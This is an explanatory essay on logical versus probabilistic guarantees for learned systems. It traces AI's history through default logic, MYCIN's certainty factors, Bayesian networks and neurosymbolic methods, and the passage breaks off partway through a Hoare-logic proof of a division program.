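# Logic, Probability and the Verification of Learned Systems

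## What is the difference between a logical and a probabilistic guarantee?

Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to prove that a system has a stated property, or to find a case where the property fails. It is established in industry, and Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2021) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among its users. Its methods come from mathematical logic, where a conclusion either follows from the assumptions or does not. Probability theory offers another kind of assurance, a limit on how likely a failure is.

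Early researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took logic as their foundation, and many later ones took probability, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell recounts in *Unifying Logic and Probability* (2015). Most of today's AI systems are learned systems, whose behaviour was fitted to data by an algorithm rather than written out by a programmer. People who depend on these systems want guarantees about them, and it matters whether those guarantees are logical or probabilistic.

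### Possible worlds

A possible world is a description of one way things could be, complete enough to settle whether any given sentence is true. In the simplest logical language, propositional logic, a world is a list that marks each basic statement true or false, so three basic statements give eight worlds. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every world where the first is true. For example, "There is a burglary and an earthquake" entails "there is a burglary". Logicians write "α entails β" as α ⊨ β. If T(α) is the set of worlds where α is true, then α ⊨ β means that T(α) ⊆ T(β). A sentence that is true in every world is valid. A world where α is true and β is false is a counterexample, and if even one exists, however far-fetched, α does not entail β.

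Probability keeps the same worlds and adds weights. Each world ω has a probability P(ω) between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of all the worlds add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is then the total weight of the worlds where it is true:

P(α) = Σ P(ω), summed over the worlds ω in T(α).

Russell illustrates this with an example from Judea Pearl, the inventor of Bayesian networks (diagrams that show how uncertain facts depend on one another). A burglary or an earthquake may set off a house's alarm. The probability of a burglary is 0.003 and that of an earthquake is 0.002. The two are independent, so the probability of both is the product of these numbers. In standard logic, an "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so "if there is a burglary, there is an earthquake" is false only when there is a burglary and no earthquake.

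| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.003 × 0.002 = 0.000006 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.003 × 0.998 = 0.002994 | no |
| no | yes | 0.997 × 0.002 = 0.001994 | yes |
| no | no | 0.997 × 0.998 = 0.995006 | yes |

Russell has eight worlds because the alarm may or may not sound in each of these four cases, but the alarm does not affect whether the sentence is true. A burglary without an earthquake is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to make the sentence invalid in logic. Yet the sentence is true in the other three cases, so its probability is 0.000006 + 0.001994 + 0.995006 = 0.997006.

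That high probability makes a silly claim look well supported. Nearly all of the 0.997006 comes from worlds with no burglary, where the sentence is true simply because its first part is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) treats this as a general defect of logic's "if", because every such sentence with an unlikely first part is likely to be true. The probability of an earthquake given a burglary is a better measure. It is the weight of the worlds with both divided by the weight of the worlds with a burglary, 0.000006 / 0.003, which is only 0.002. The same problem arises in writing requirements for machines. "If a pedestrian steps out, the car brakes" could have a probability close to 1 for a car that never brakes, if pedestrians seldom step out.

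The logical verdict depends only on which worlds are possible, while the probability also depends on how those worlds are weighted. If the house were in a district with more crime, where the probability of a burglary is 0.3, the sentence's probability would drop to 1 − 0.3 × 0.998 = 0.7006. The logical verdict would not change, because the same worlds would still be possible. Changing it requires ruling out worlds, for instance by assuming that burglaries happen only during earthquakes. The weights have to come from outside the mathematics. The standard rules of probability, which Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933, let people calculate new probabilities from old ones but leave the starting values almost entirely open, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains.

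A logical guarantee is a proof that a property holds in every case covered by the stated assumptions. A probabilistic guarantee is a bound on how likely the property is to fail, given a stated source of randomness. Its proof can be just as rigorous, because once the weights on possible worlds are fixed, a claim about a probability is itself true or false. For example, Russell points out that if the burglary sentence has probability 0.997006, a burglary and an earthquake together have at most that probability, since the sentence is true in every world where both occur. Nilsson's *Probabilistic Logic* (1986) generalised entailment along these lines, with ordinary entailment as the special case where every probability is 0 or 1. Even a failure probability of zero is a weaker guarantee than a logical one, because a counterexample may exist but have zero weight.

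### The verification question

In verification, computer scientists ask whether a system M satisfies a property P in an environment E, which Wing writes as E, M ⊨ P. P is the specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. M might be the code that lets a computer communicate with its printer, and E a description of the operating system around it. Or M might be a program whose parts lock shared files while they work, and P the requirement that those parts never get stuck waiting for one another. When M is a learned system, Wing adds a term for data. The symbol ⊨ means entailment. Here the possible runs of the system take the place of worlds, and P must hold in every run that E and M allow.

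*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verifier as a procedure that takes E, M and P and returns yes or no. If the answer is no, the verifier normally supplies a counterexample, a run of the system in which P fails, which engineers can use to find the fault. Some tools also supply a certificate with a yes answer so that others can check the proof.

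Logical verification uses no probabilities, even when nobody knows what the environment will do. As Seshia and colleagues explain, engineers usually let the modelled environment behave in any way within certain constraints, and they often allow it more behaviours than the real one has. A proof still applies to the real system, because a property that holds in every run of the model also holds in the smaller set of real runs. But a counterexample may not apply, since it may rely on something that never happens.

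A proof cannot establish that its own assumptions are true, and if any part of E is false, the guarantee lapses. According to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion (1 minus its probability) is never more than the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If a safety proof rests on ten assumptions and each is 99 percent certain, the uncertainty of its conclusion is at most 10 percent. It can reach 10 percent when the argument needs all ten assumptions and they are consistent with one another. An engineer with a flawless proof may therefore still need to estimate how likely its assumptions are to hold.

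Verifiers differ in how far one can trust them and in how often they reach a verdict. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) allows a verifier to return "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it accepts. Either property is easy to achieve without the other. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but settles nothing. A program that searches for counterexamples for a minute, and returns "true" if it finds none, always reaches a verdict but is sometimes wrong.

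Many practical verifiers give up completeness for speed. Suppose the property is that a system's output stays above zero, and the real outputs lie between 0.2 and 0.9. A fast method that uses rough bounds may establish only that they lie between −0.1 and 1.3. The method is sound because this range contains the real one, but it cannot prove the property because the range includes values below zero. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, uses "don't know" for the state in which the property holds but the verifier cannot prove it.

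Soundness is also a claim about software, and verifiers have bugs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes one way to catch them. One set of test problems, SoundnessBench, contains only false properties, some with counterexamples that are hard to find with the usual search methods. If a verifier reports one of these properties as proved, it probably has a bug.

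### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

People call a system or a guarantee probabilistic for at least three reasons, and they often slide from one to another without noticing.

A probabilistic guarantee may rest on random choices made by the system itself. Steele and Aldous (1992), in *Probability and Algorithms*, give the example of a program that checks whether two long algebraic formulas always agree. The program picks random values for the variables and evaluates both formulas. If the results differ, it has found a counterexample, which proves that the formulas are different. If the results match, the formulas are almost certainly the same, because two different formulas of this type agree at a randomly chosen point with probability zero. That holds for real numbers, but a computer chooses from a finite set, so a small chance of error remains. The guarantee covers every pair of such formulas,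 because the only randomness is in the program's choice of values.

In other cases the program makes no random choices and its inputs arrive at random. A program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time until somebody repairs the fault. Its failures can still be described by a probability, because nobody knows in advance which inputs trigger a failure or when one of them will arrive. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that some software experts for years dismissed the idea of a program's reliability, on the grounds that software failed systematically and probability therefore didn't apply. The probability of failure depends on both the program and its input distribution, the probabilities with which different inputs occur. Littlewood (2000) notes in *The Problems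 of Assessing Software Reliability* that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

Uncertainty can also come from an observer's limited evidence about a fact that is already settled. In *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability*, Halpern (1989) distinguishes the probability that a randomly chosen bird flies, which is a statistic about birds, from the probability that Tweety, a particular bird, flies. Tweety either flies or does not, so a probability of 0.9 expresses how strongly somebody believes that it does.

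Engineers often need the last two together. Bishop and colleagues consider a safety system that handles 4,602 randomly chosen demands without a failure. An assessor may then conclude, with 99 percent confidence, that the system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. The failure rate refers to demands that arrive at random, while the 99 percent refers to the strength of the assessor's evidence. A system that failed on an average of one demand in a thousand would have only about a 1 percent chance of handling all 4,602 without a failure (0.999^4602 ≈ 0.01). Many statisticians would define the confidence level as how often the procedure gives a correct bound when repeated on fresh samples, whereas Bishop and colleagues read it as a degree of belief. On either reading, more testing can raise the confidence without making the system any safer.

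A logical guarantee covers every random choice the system could make and every input that E allows, so we don't need to know how likely any of them is. A probabilistic guarantee means little without a stated source for the probability, which can be the system's random choices, the inputs, or the limits of the evidence.

### Learned systems

The most important learned systems are neural networks. A neural network is an arithmetic function with many adjustable numbers. Its basic unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing anything negative with zero. A unit with weights 2 and −1 and constant 0.5, given the inputs 1 and 3, computes 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5 and outputs 0. A network chains layers of these units, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. A classifier network ends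 with one score for each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the outputs on example data closer to the desired ones. The weights stay fixed after training.

A trained classifier, as a mathematical function, gives the same output for the same input every time. Wing describes such models as inherently probabilistic and calls the numbers on a network's connections probabilities, but the weights in ordinary networks are not probabilities, since they can be −3 or 250. Chance enters when models are trained and used. Training usually involves random draws, a chatbot typically picks each next word by a weighted draw from the scores its network computes, and nobody can fully predict the inputs. Hardware also adds a little variation, because computers round their numbers and the result of a long sum can therefore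 depend on the order of the additions, which may vary from run to run. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the ideal mathematical function and still give a wrong verdict on the network as it actually runs.

The claim "Every image that differs from this one by no more than a given amount gets the same label" is about a fixed function, so it is true or false like any claim about a conventional program, and in principle someone could prove it or find a counterexample. Are learned systems hard to verify mainly because logic and probability clash, as people commonly say, or more because specifications are missing and the systems are so large? How much have attempts to bring probability into verification achieved?

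## Why did artificial intelligence divide over logic and probability?

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, wanted programs that act on what they can prove. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, described a program that stores its knowledge as sentences of logic and chooses a strategy by proving that it reaches the goal. To get someone to the airport, the program would start from sentences about where the car is and what driving does. It would then prove that walking to the car and driving it gets the person there.

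McCarthy and Hayes gave two reasons for not attaching a probability to every such sentence. It was unclear how to assign probabilities to sentences with quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some") in a way that matched how strongly people believe them. People also ordinarily lack the information needed to choose the numbers. A language that required such numbers would be "epistemologically inadequate", meaning nobody could use it in practice to write down the facts they have.

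To see the trouble with quantifiers, suppose that each bird flies with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all of a thousand birds fly is then 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, and it approaches zero as the number of birds grows. Yet people rely on "birds fly" as a good rule. The mathematician Haim Gaifman had already worked out in 1964 how to give quantified sentences consistent probabilities. But as Russell explains, specifying a single probability model in this way required a number for every sentence about particular objects, plus constraints on infinitely many other sentences, which made the shortage of numbers worse.

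McCarthy and Hayes accepted that a program would eventually need statements about the probabilities of events. "This coin lands heads with probability one half" is true or false like any other sentence, and a program can reason about it with ordinary logic. But they objected to assigning a numerical degree of confidence to each sentence the program holds.

### Reasoning by default

A program that acts only on proofs soon gets stuck, because most everyday rules have exceptions. Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that new premises never cancel an old conclusion. But people often cancel conclusions, as when they assume that Tweety the bird can fly and then learn that Tweety is a penguin. In the late 1970s McCarthy and others began to design non-monotonic logics, in which new premises can cancel old conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) dates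 the field's maturity to a special journal issue in 1980.

In Raymond Reiter's version, default logic, a rule has three parts and needs no numbers: if you believe α, and β is consistent with everything else you believe, you conclude γ. For Tweety, α is "Tweety is a bird", and both β and γ are "Tweety flies". Once you learn that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins cannot fly, β is no longer consistent with your beliefs and the rule does not apply.

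Defaults can conflict, though. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both. Applying either rule blocks the other, so the theory has two "extensions", or consistent sets of conclusions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. A cautious reasoner accepts only what holds in every extension, and so concludes nothing about Nixon's pacifism, while a bold reasoner picks one extension. Someone working with probabilities would want to know what proportion of Quaker Republicans are pacifists, which is the kind of figure that McCarthy and Hayes said people lack.

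It is reasonable to draw no conclusion about Nixon, but the same caution can block conclusions that everybody wants. McCarthy and Hayes had identified the frame problem, the need to spell out everything that an event does not change. If John wakes up and then eats breakfast, ordinary logic cannot establish that he is still awake unless somebody adds a rule that eating breakfast leaves him awake. McCarthy hoped to solve this with circumscription, a method that assumes nothing is abnormal unless the premises force it to be. Facts would then persist by default, and only an abnormal event could end them.

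In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), Hanks and McDermott tested circumscription on a story in which somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots a person. Loading makes the gun loaded, and a shot from a loaded gun kills. Everything else persists by default, so a death counts as an abnormality. In the intended version of the story the person dies, and the death is the only abnormality. But in another version the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, without explanation, and the person survives. The unloading is then the only abnormality. Neither abnormality can be removed from its version, so circumscription supports only the conclusion that either the person died or the gun became unloaded. Hanks and McDermott found that default logic failed in the same way, as did a non-monotonic logic that McDermott had helped to invent.

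People reject the second story because nothing happened to unload the gun. A probability would express this easily. If guns became unloaded during one wait in a thousand, the person would die with probability 0.999. The logics could represent exceptions but had no built-in way to represent which ones were unlikely.

### Certainty factors

The builders of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, had to use numbers because a doctor's rules are seldom certain. In the mid-1970s Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan devised certainty factors for MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections. According to *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016), they wanted to avoid the simplifying assumptions of medical programs that used probability. Those programs usually assumed that a patient had exactly one of the listed diseases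 and that the symptoms were independent of one another given the disease.

A certainty factor is a number between −1 and 1 that represents how far a piece of evidence changes someone's belief in a conclusion. In Heckerman's example, two neighbours telephone Mr Holmes to say his burglar alarm is ringing. Dr Watson is a practical joker, so his call supports "the alarm is ringing" with a factor of 0.5. Mrs Gibbons is more reliable, so her call supports it with a factor of 0.9. The alarm in turn supports "there is a burglary" with a factor of 0.99. Two positive factors x and y for the same conclusion combine as x + y − xy, so the alarm has a combined factor of 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. Factors along a chain multiply, so the burglary has a factor of 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94.

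Holmes now recalls that earthquakes can set off his alarm, and he hears on the radio that there has been one. He should think a burglary less likely, because the earthquake accounts for the ringing. The model instead raises the factor for a burglary. If the newscast supports an earthquake with a factor of 0.9998 and an earthquake supports the alarm with a factor of 0.95, the factor for the alarm rises from 0.95 to 0.997, which raises the factor for a burglary from 0.94 to 0.99.

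Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglaries does not fix this. If no neighbour had called, news of an earthquake should not change Holmes's belief in a burglary, but the new rule would lower it. Heckerman attributes the fault to treating uncertain rules like logical ones. In logic, the rule "if A then B" allows one to conclude B from A regardless of how A became known or what else is true. An uncertain rule's force can depend on both. For the same reason, certainty factors overcount evidence from a common source. After the Chernobyl disaster, radio, television and newspaper reports of thousands of deaths would have counted as three pieces of evidence even if they all came from one telephone interview.

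In 1976 Adams showed in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that the factors could also put diagnoses in the wrong order. Suppose that evidence raises the probability of one disease from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first disease is still more probable, but the second has the higher certainty factor, 0.75 compared with 0.5, because the factor measures the change in probability. MYCIN nevertheless gave good advice. Adams thought this was probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and warned that the method might not work as well in other fields.

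Adams also found that much of the scheme was ordinary probability theory with hidden assumptions of independence. Heckerman later proved that the rule for combining x and y follows exactly from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. This condition is essentially impossible to satisfy with more than two possible diseases, so MYCIN's assumptions were stronger than those its designers had set out to avoid.

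### "Probability is all that is needed"

Peter Cheeseman, of the research institute SRI International, attacked both the logicians and the inventors of new numerical schemes. He argued in *In Defense of Probability* (1985) that probability was enough for all reasoning under uncertainty, and that people had invented alternatives because they misunderstood it. The title echoed "In Defence of Logic", a 1977 paper in which Hayes, McCarthy's co-author, defended logic against new languages for representing knowledge.

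Cheeseman thought most of the misunderstandings came from defining probability as a frequency, the share of past cases in which something happened. On that definition, one success in one trial makes the next success certain, and an event without precedents has no probability at all. He instead defined probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes a proposition given particular evidence. Two people with different evidence can then assign different probabilities to the same proposition without either being wrong.

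This definition answered the complaint about missing data. A doctor may never have seen a patient with a particular combination of symptoms, but can still have a degree of belief about the cause. Where the evidence did not settle a probability, Cheeseman proposed the principle of maximum entropy, which spreads belief as evenly as the known facts allow. If nothing is known about how two symptoms interact, the principle treats them as independent. It also gives a six on a die a probability of 1/6, even if the die is known to be loaded but nobody knows which face it favours. Someone rolling the loaded die, unlike someone rolling a fair one, should expect to revise the 1/6 as results come in.

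That is a reasonable basis for a single bet, but it does not provide knowledge of how often sixes come up. "Evenly" can also be ambiguous. Cheeseman considered a ship lost in the Atlantic. Spreading belief evenly over square miles makes the ship more likely to be near the equator, where the ocean is wider, than near the poles, while spreading it evenly over latitudes does not. Cheeseman's remedy was to analyze each problem carefully, which is sensible but hard to automate.

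MYCIN's designers had also reported that an expert agreed that three observations supported a streptococcal infection to degree 0.7. The expert would not accept that they therefore supported its absence to degree 0.3. Cheeseman replied that the designers had ignored the probability of infection before the observations. If the infection had aprior probability of 0.01, the observations lowered the probability of its absence from 0.99 to 0.3, so the 0.3 did not mean that they supported its absence.

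Cheeseman objected to the form of logical argument. A logician needs only one path from the axioms to the theorem, and other considerations cannot weaken a valid proof. To find a probability, one has to combine all the relevant evidence, because any of it may change the result. In his view, default logic forced this kind of reasoning into the form of a proof. He thought "all birds fly unless proved otherwise" should simply be "most birds fly", one piece of evidence among others about a particular bird. Cheeseman regarded logic as an approximation to probability, useful when propositions are so probable that one can treat them as certain.

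Cheeseman also appealed to a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox. Cox assumed that a single number represents how plausible a proposition is, that the scale agrees with logic at its ends, that a proposition becomes less plausible as its negation becomes more so, and that neither the order of the evidence nor the wording of the problem affects the answer. From a few requirements like these, he derived the standard rules of probability. Any rival scheme with one number per proposition must therefore violate a requirement or be equivalent to probability. The statistician Dennis Lindley was just as confident in probability. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, Lindley (1987) challenged the inventors of other methods to produce anything that probability could not do better.

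Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy logic, thought that probability theory was not expressive enough. His example in *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI* (Zadeh, 1985) was the sentence "it is very likely that Mary is young". "Young" has no sharp boundary, so someone who is certain that Mary is 34 may still hesitate to call her young. Fuzzy logic handles this with degrees of truth, so that "Mary is young" might be true to degree 0.6. Cheeseman's answer was to describe a vague class by a typical member and ask how probable an object's features would be if it belonged to the class. This gives a usable number, but it replaces a question about what a word means with one about how members of a class vary.

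In a friendlier reply, *Let Many Flowers Bloom*, Joseph Halpern called probability the best and best understood method available and expected it to prevail in many applications. He argued that this did not make it right for every application, or for every part of one. He added that the old problems of where the probabilities come from and how to compute with them remained.

Most AI researchers ignored probability mainly because of those two problems. According to Parsons (1994), in *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence*, the prevailing opinion in the mid-1980s was that probabilistic methods took too much computation and too much data for realistic use. Researchers who disagreed felt that they were not getting a fair hearing, so they organised their own conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, first held in Los Angeles in July 1985. Eric Horvitz, who attended as a new graduate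 student, recalls in *Reflections about Judea Pearl and his Contributions* (2012) that the field treated uncertainty as a nuisance and probability as "a foreign antigen", a throwback to number-crunching with little bearing on how people think. The blog post *Funny AI history fact* (2007) quotes the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff as saying that the main American AI society had voted, around 1984, that probability was irrelevant to AI, but neither Parsons nor Horvitz mentions such a vote.

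### How Bayesian networks reduced the numbers

At that first meeting Judea Pearl drew "networks of belief" on a blackboard. These Bayesian networks largely answered the practical objection. Each uncertain fact is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the probability of the second. Leaving out an arrow amounts to assuming independence. The builder gives every node a small table of probabilities, one for each combination of the nodes that point to it.

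Holmes's problem has six yes-or-no variables: burglary (b), earthquake (e), alarm (a), newscast (n), Watson's call (w) and Gibbons's call (g). They have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. Without assumptions, Holmes would have to supply 63 probabilities, the last one following from the rule that they add up to 1. In Heckerman's network, burglaries and earthquakes affect the alarm, the alarm affects both calls, and earthquakes affect the news. The probability of any combination is then a product of entries from the small tables:

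P(e, b, a, n, w, g) = P(e) P(b) P(a | e, b) P(n | e) P(w | a) P(g | a).

The bar means "given". Twelve numbers are needed: four for the alarm, two each for the newscast and the two calls, and one each for the burglary and the earthquake. The saving grows rapidly with the number of variables.

| Assumption | Numbers for 6 variables | Numbers for 30 variables |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 1,073,741,823 |
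| A Bayesian network | 12 | at most 240, if no node has more than three arrows into it |
| All the others independent, given one variable | 11 | 59 |
| All independent | 6 | 30 |

The third row shows the simplification that MYCIN's designers rejected. In the Holmes example, the network needs only one more number than this simplification, and it does not assume that the two calls are independent once we know whether there was a burglary.

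The network also handles the earthquake correctly. With Heckerman's figures, the probability of a burglary is 0.0001 before anybody calls, about 0.0016 after both calls, and about 0.0006 after the newscast. Heckerman also showed how to translate between certainty factors and changes in odds, so the two methods can be compared. If evidence multiplies the odds of a conclusion by λ, and λ is at least 1, the certainty factor is (λ − 1)/λ. The two calls multiply the odds of a burglary by 16, which gives 0.94, the same as before. The calls and the newscast together multiply them by only 5.9, which gives 0.83, where MYCIN's rules gave 0.99.

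Experts also found the tables easier to fill in. Doctors are more comfortable estimating how often a disease causes a symptom than how often a symptom indicates a disease, because the second figure depends on how common all the possible diseases are. With an expert system like MYCIN, they had to reason from symptom to disease, but in a network they can point the arrows from cause to effect and let the computer calculate how likely each disease is given the symptoms.

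Pearl's method did not remove either difficulty. If almost everything affects almost everything else, the tables are as large as before, and exact calculation in large, densely connected networks can take too long to be practical. The independence claims may also be false, in which case the answer will be wrong even if the computer calculates correctly. But many real problems have few direct influences, and that was enough to change opinions. *Introduction for the Section “Modern Causal Inference”* credits Pearl's 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, with winning over leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps within a few years.

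### More than two camps

An account of AI's history as logic against probability is too simple because it leaves out neural networks. Luger (2025), in *Current AI*, divides the field's history into symbolic, probabilistic, neural and evolutionary traditions. Research on neural networks, often called connectionism, is as old as AI itself, and Frank Rosenblatt was training a simple network called the perceptron in the late 1950s. Connectionists doubted that people had to write knowledge down at all, and hoped that a network would acquire it by adjusting its weights. They were less concerned with whether beliefs should carry probabilities.

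Pearl agreed with the logicians on that question. The builder of a Bayesian network names every variable, draws every influence as an arrow and can defend every number. In *Engines of Evidence*, Pearl describes filling the computer with "local chunks of probabilistic knowledge" about a disease and its symptoms, much as the builder of an expert system supplies rules. A critic who thinks that earthquakes do not trigger alarms can find that arrow and remove it, whereas no single weight in a large neural network corresponds to such a claim.

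Both logical and probabilistic systems can learn from data. Luger describes ID3, a program that sorts past borrowers with a tree of questions about such things as income and credit history. From 14 records, it learned the rule that everyone with an income of up to $15,000 is a high credit risk. This rule is as logical and readable as one a person might write. Bayesian networks can also be learned. Parsons reports that two of the three prize-winning student papers at the 1993 uncertainty conference were about building them from raw data.

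Whether to represent uncertainty with probabilities was a separate choice from whether to write knowledge down or fit it to data. The second choice matters more for anyone who wants to inspect a system. A person can check each assumption in a hand-built Bayesian network, even though the network is entirely probabilistic. A trained image classifier may be deterministic when it runs, but a reader can learn almost nothing from its millions of weights.

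Statistical learning took over in stages. Russell describes AI as isolated from statistics until the 1990s, although the two fields had begun to meet earlier; AISTATS's *Artificial Intelligence and Statistics 1985* records a joint workshop in Princeton three months before the Los Angeles conference. Around 1990, a group at IBM built a translation program using statistics from the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament, with hardly any grammar written by linguists. Speech recognition had already adopted statistical methods. As text, images and computing power became cheap, methods that improved with more data overtook those that needed more experts. Luger describes symbolic AI as the field's main focus through the 1990s and notes that much of it survived by becoming part of ordinary software.

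In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a contest in labelling photographs with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. Within a few years neural networks had displaced most other methods in vision, speech and translation. The chatbots that followed produce a probability for each possible next word, but they calculate it from learned weights, not from a model in which somebody has stated what depends on what. Statistical learning therefore prevailed, but not quite in the form that Cheeseman and Pearl had argued for.

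### Attempts to join logic and probability

Logicians noticed at once that a Bayesian network deals with a fixed list of facts and cannot express a general rule about all houses or all patients. Holmes's network covers one house, so a street of fifty needs fifty copies of the burglary and alarm nodes, whereas a logician can state the rule once for all of them. Russell writes that the rules of chess take about one page in a logic with quantifiers and variables, and about 100,000 pages in propositional logic, which lacks them.

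One approach was to add probabilities to logic. In Nilsson's probabilistic logic, a user can give any propositional sentence a probability and calculate what probabilities other sentences can have. If "there is a burglary" has probability 0.9 and "if there is a burglary, the alarm rings" has probability 0.8, the probability that the alarm rings is between 0.7 and 0.8. This is a range because many ways of weighting the possible worlds fit the two premises. Nilsson, like Cheeseman, suggested choosing the most even weighting, which here gives 0.75.

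Halpern and Fahiem Bacchus allowed probabilities inside sentences with quantifiers. In their languages one can write that, for any two houses, if the first is burgled and the second is not, the first house's alarm is more likely to ring. That would have met part of McCarthy and Hayes's complaint, since the sentence doesn't require numbers that nobody has. But each such sentence only narrows the range of possible models, and it is hard to write enough sentences to leave exactly one model.

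Markov logic networks define a single model by attaching a weight to each logical rule. A world that breaks a rule becomes less probable, but not impossible. If "a burglary makes the alarm ring" has weight 2, a world with one burglary that doesn't set off the alarm is e² ≈ 7.4 times less probable than a world that breaks no rule and is otherwise equal in weight. Weighted rules suit data about people and their relationships, where most rules have exceptions. But Russell points out that weights learned with ten objects may be wrong with a hundred. Adding objects irrelevant to a question can even change the answer by any amount.

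Russell and colleagues took the opposite route and gave Bayesian networks the variables and quantifiers of logic. Their language BLOG also allows uncertainty about which objects exist. This matters whenever a computer has to identify objects from raw signals. In 2002 the database CiteSeer listed more than 120 different books by Russell and Peter Norvig because it treated misprinted references as separate works. A BLOG model can include the possibility that two references are to the same book.

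The most impressive application is NET-VISA, which looks for nuclear tests in the records of earthquake sensors. It has to infer how many events took place from signals of which 90 percent are false alarms. In 2009 the United Nations' automatic system missed 27.4 percent of the 27,294 events of magnitude 3 to 4, and NET-VISA missed 11.1 percent. However, NET-VISA needed a specially designed algorithm. General-purpose calculation in such languages was too slow for most real uses, which was also the old complaint about computing with probabilities.

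Neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit reasoning, are the current form of the project. One kind feeds a network's outputs into a probabilistic logic. In DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, a network might classify one handwritten digit as a 3 with probability 0.9 and another as a 5 with probability 0.8. A logical rule for addition then gives the reading 3 + 5 = 8 a probability of 0.72. People can inspect the addition rule but not how the network classifies the digits.

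The more successful arrangement of 2025 and 2026 keeps the logic outside the network. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2025, is a neural network trained to write proofs in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks every step. It solved three of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and by 2026 mathematicians were using the same arrangement on research problems. The network's guesses need not be reliable, because the checker rejects any proof with a gap. However, the checker does not guarantee that the network will find a proof, or that the formal statement it proves is the one its users intended.

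## How did verifying a program come to mean proving it correct?

Alan Turing presented the idea of proving a program correct in June 1949, before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, in a short talk at Cambridge on how to check a long program. As Leroy recounts in *How can we reason about software?* (2021), Turing began with the addition of five four-digit numbers. A checker who has only the numbers and their total, 26,104, must check the whole sum at one sitting, because digits carry from one column to the next. A checker who also has the total of each column (34, 17, 29 and 23) can check each column separately, in any order, and then combine the four totals.

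Turing wanted programmers to help their checkers in the same way, by writing assertions, which are statements about what is true whenever the computer reaches a certain point in the program. His example program computed factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, by repeated addition. The checker only had to confirm that each assertion followed from the previous one and the instructions in between. To show that the program would stop, Turing gave a whole number that gets smaller at every step and never drops below zero.

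Robert Floyd rediscovered the method 18 years later and made it precise. His rules turn a flowchart with assertions into a list of purely logical statements, called verification conditions. If these conditions are all true, every assertion is true whenever the computer reaches it. Floyd also saw that a programmer might write just a few assertions and leave a computer to fill in the rest and attempt the proofs. He traced this kind of proof to ideas of Saul Gorn and of Alan Perlis, who later became one of its fiercest critics.

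In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Tony Hoare argued for proving programs correct. He called programming "an exact science" because, in principle, one can work out everything a program will do from its text by "purely deductive reasoning". Programmers at the time tried a program on some examples and fixed errors until enough examples worked. This often took more than half the time they spent on a project, and it covered only the cases they happened to try. Hoare hoped that people would one day prove the program, its compiler (the software that translates it into machine instructions) and the computer's circuits correct. Only the reliability of the electronics would then limit their confidence in the results.

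### Proving a three-line program

The modern form of Hoare's notation is {P} C {Q}, called a "Hoare triple". It means that if P is true before the program C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition, and together they specify what C must do.

Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. All values are whole numbers from zero upwards, and ":=" means "is set to".

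1. r := x
2. q := 0
3. while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := q + 1)

If x is 17 and y is 5, the remainder r falls from 17 to 12, 7 and finally 2, while the quotient q rises from 0 to 3. This run tests one pair of numbers, whereas the proof is meant to show that for every pair, if the program finishes, x = r + y × q and r < y.

The proof uses a rule for assignments and a rule for loops. The assignment rule works backwards. For a statement to be true after x := e, the same statement with e in place of x must be true before. For example, x ≤ 10 is true after x := x + 1 only if x + 1 ≤ 10 is true before. The loop rule requires an invariant, a statement that is true when the loop begins and that every pass keeps true. When the loop ends, the invariant is still true, however many passes there were, and the loop's condition is false, since otherwise the loop would have continued.

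The invariant here is x = r + y × q.

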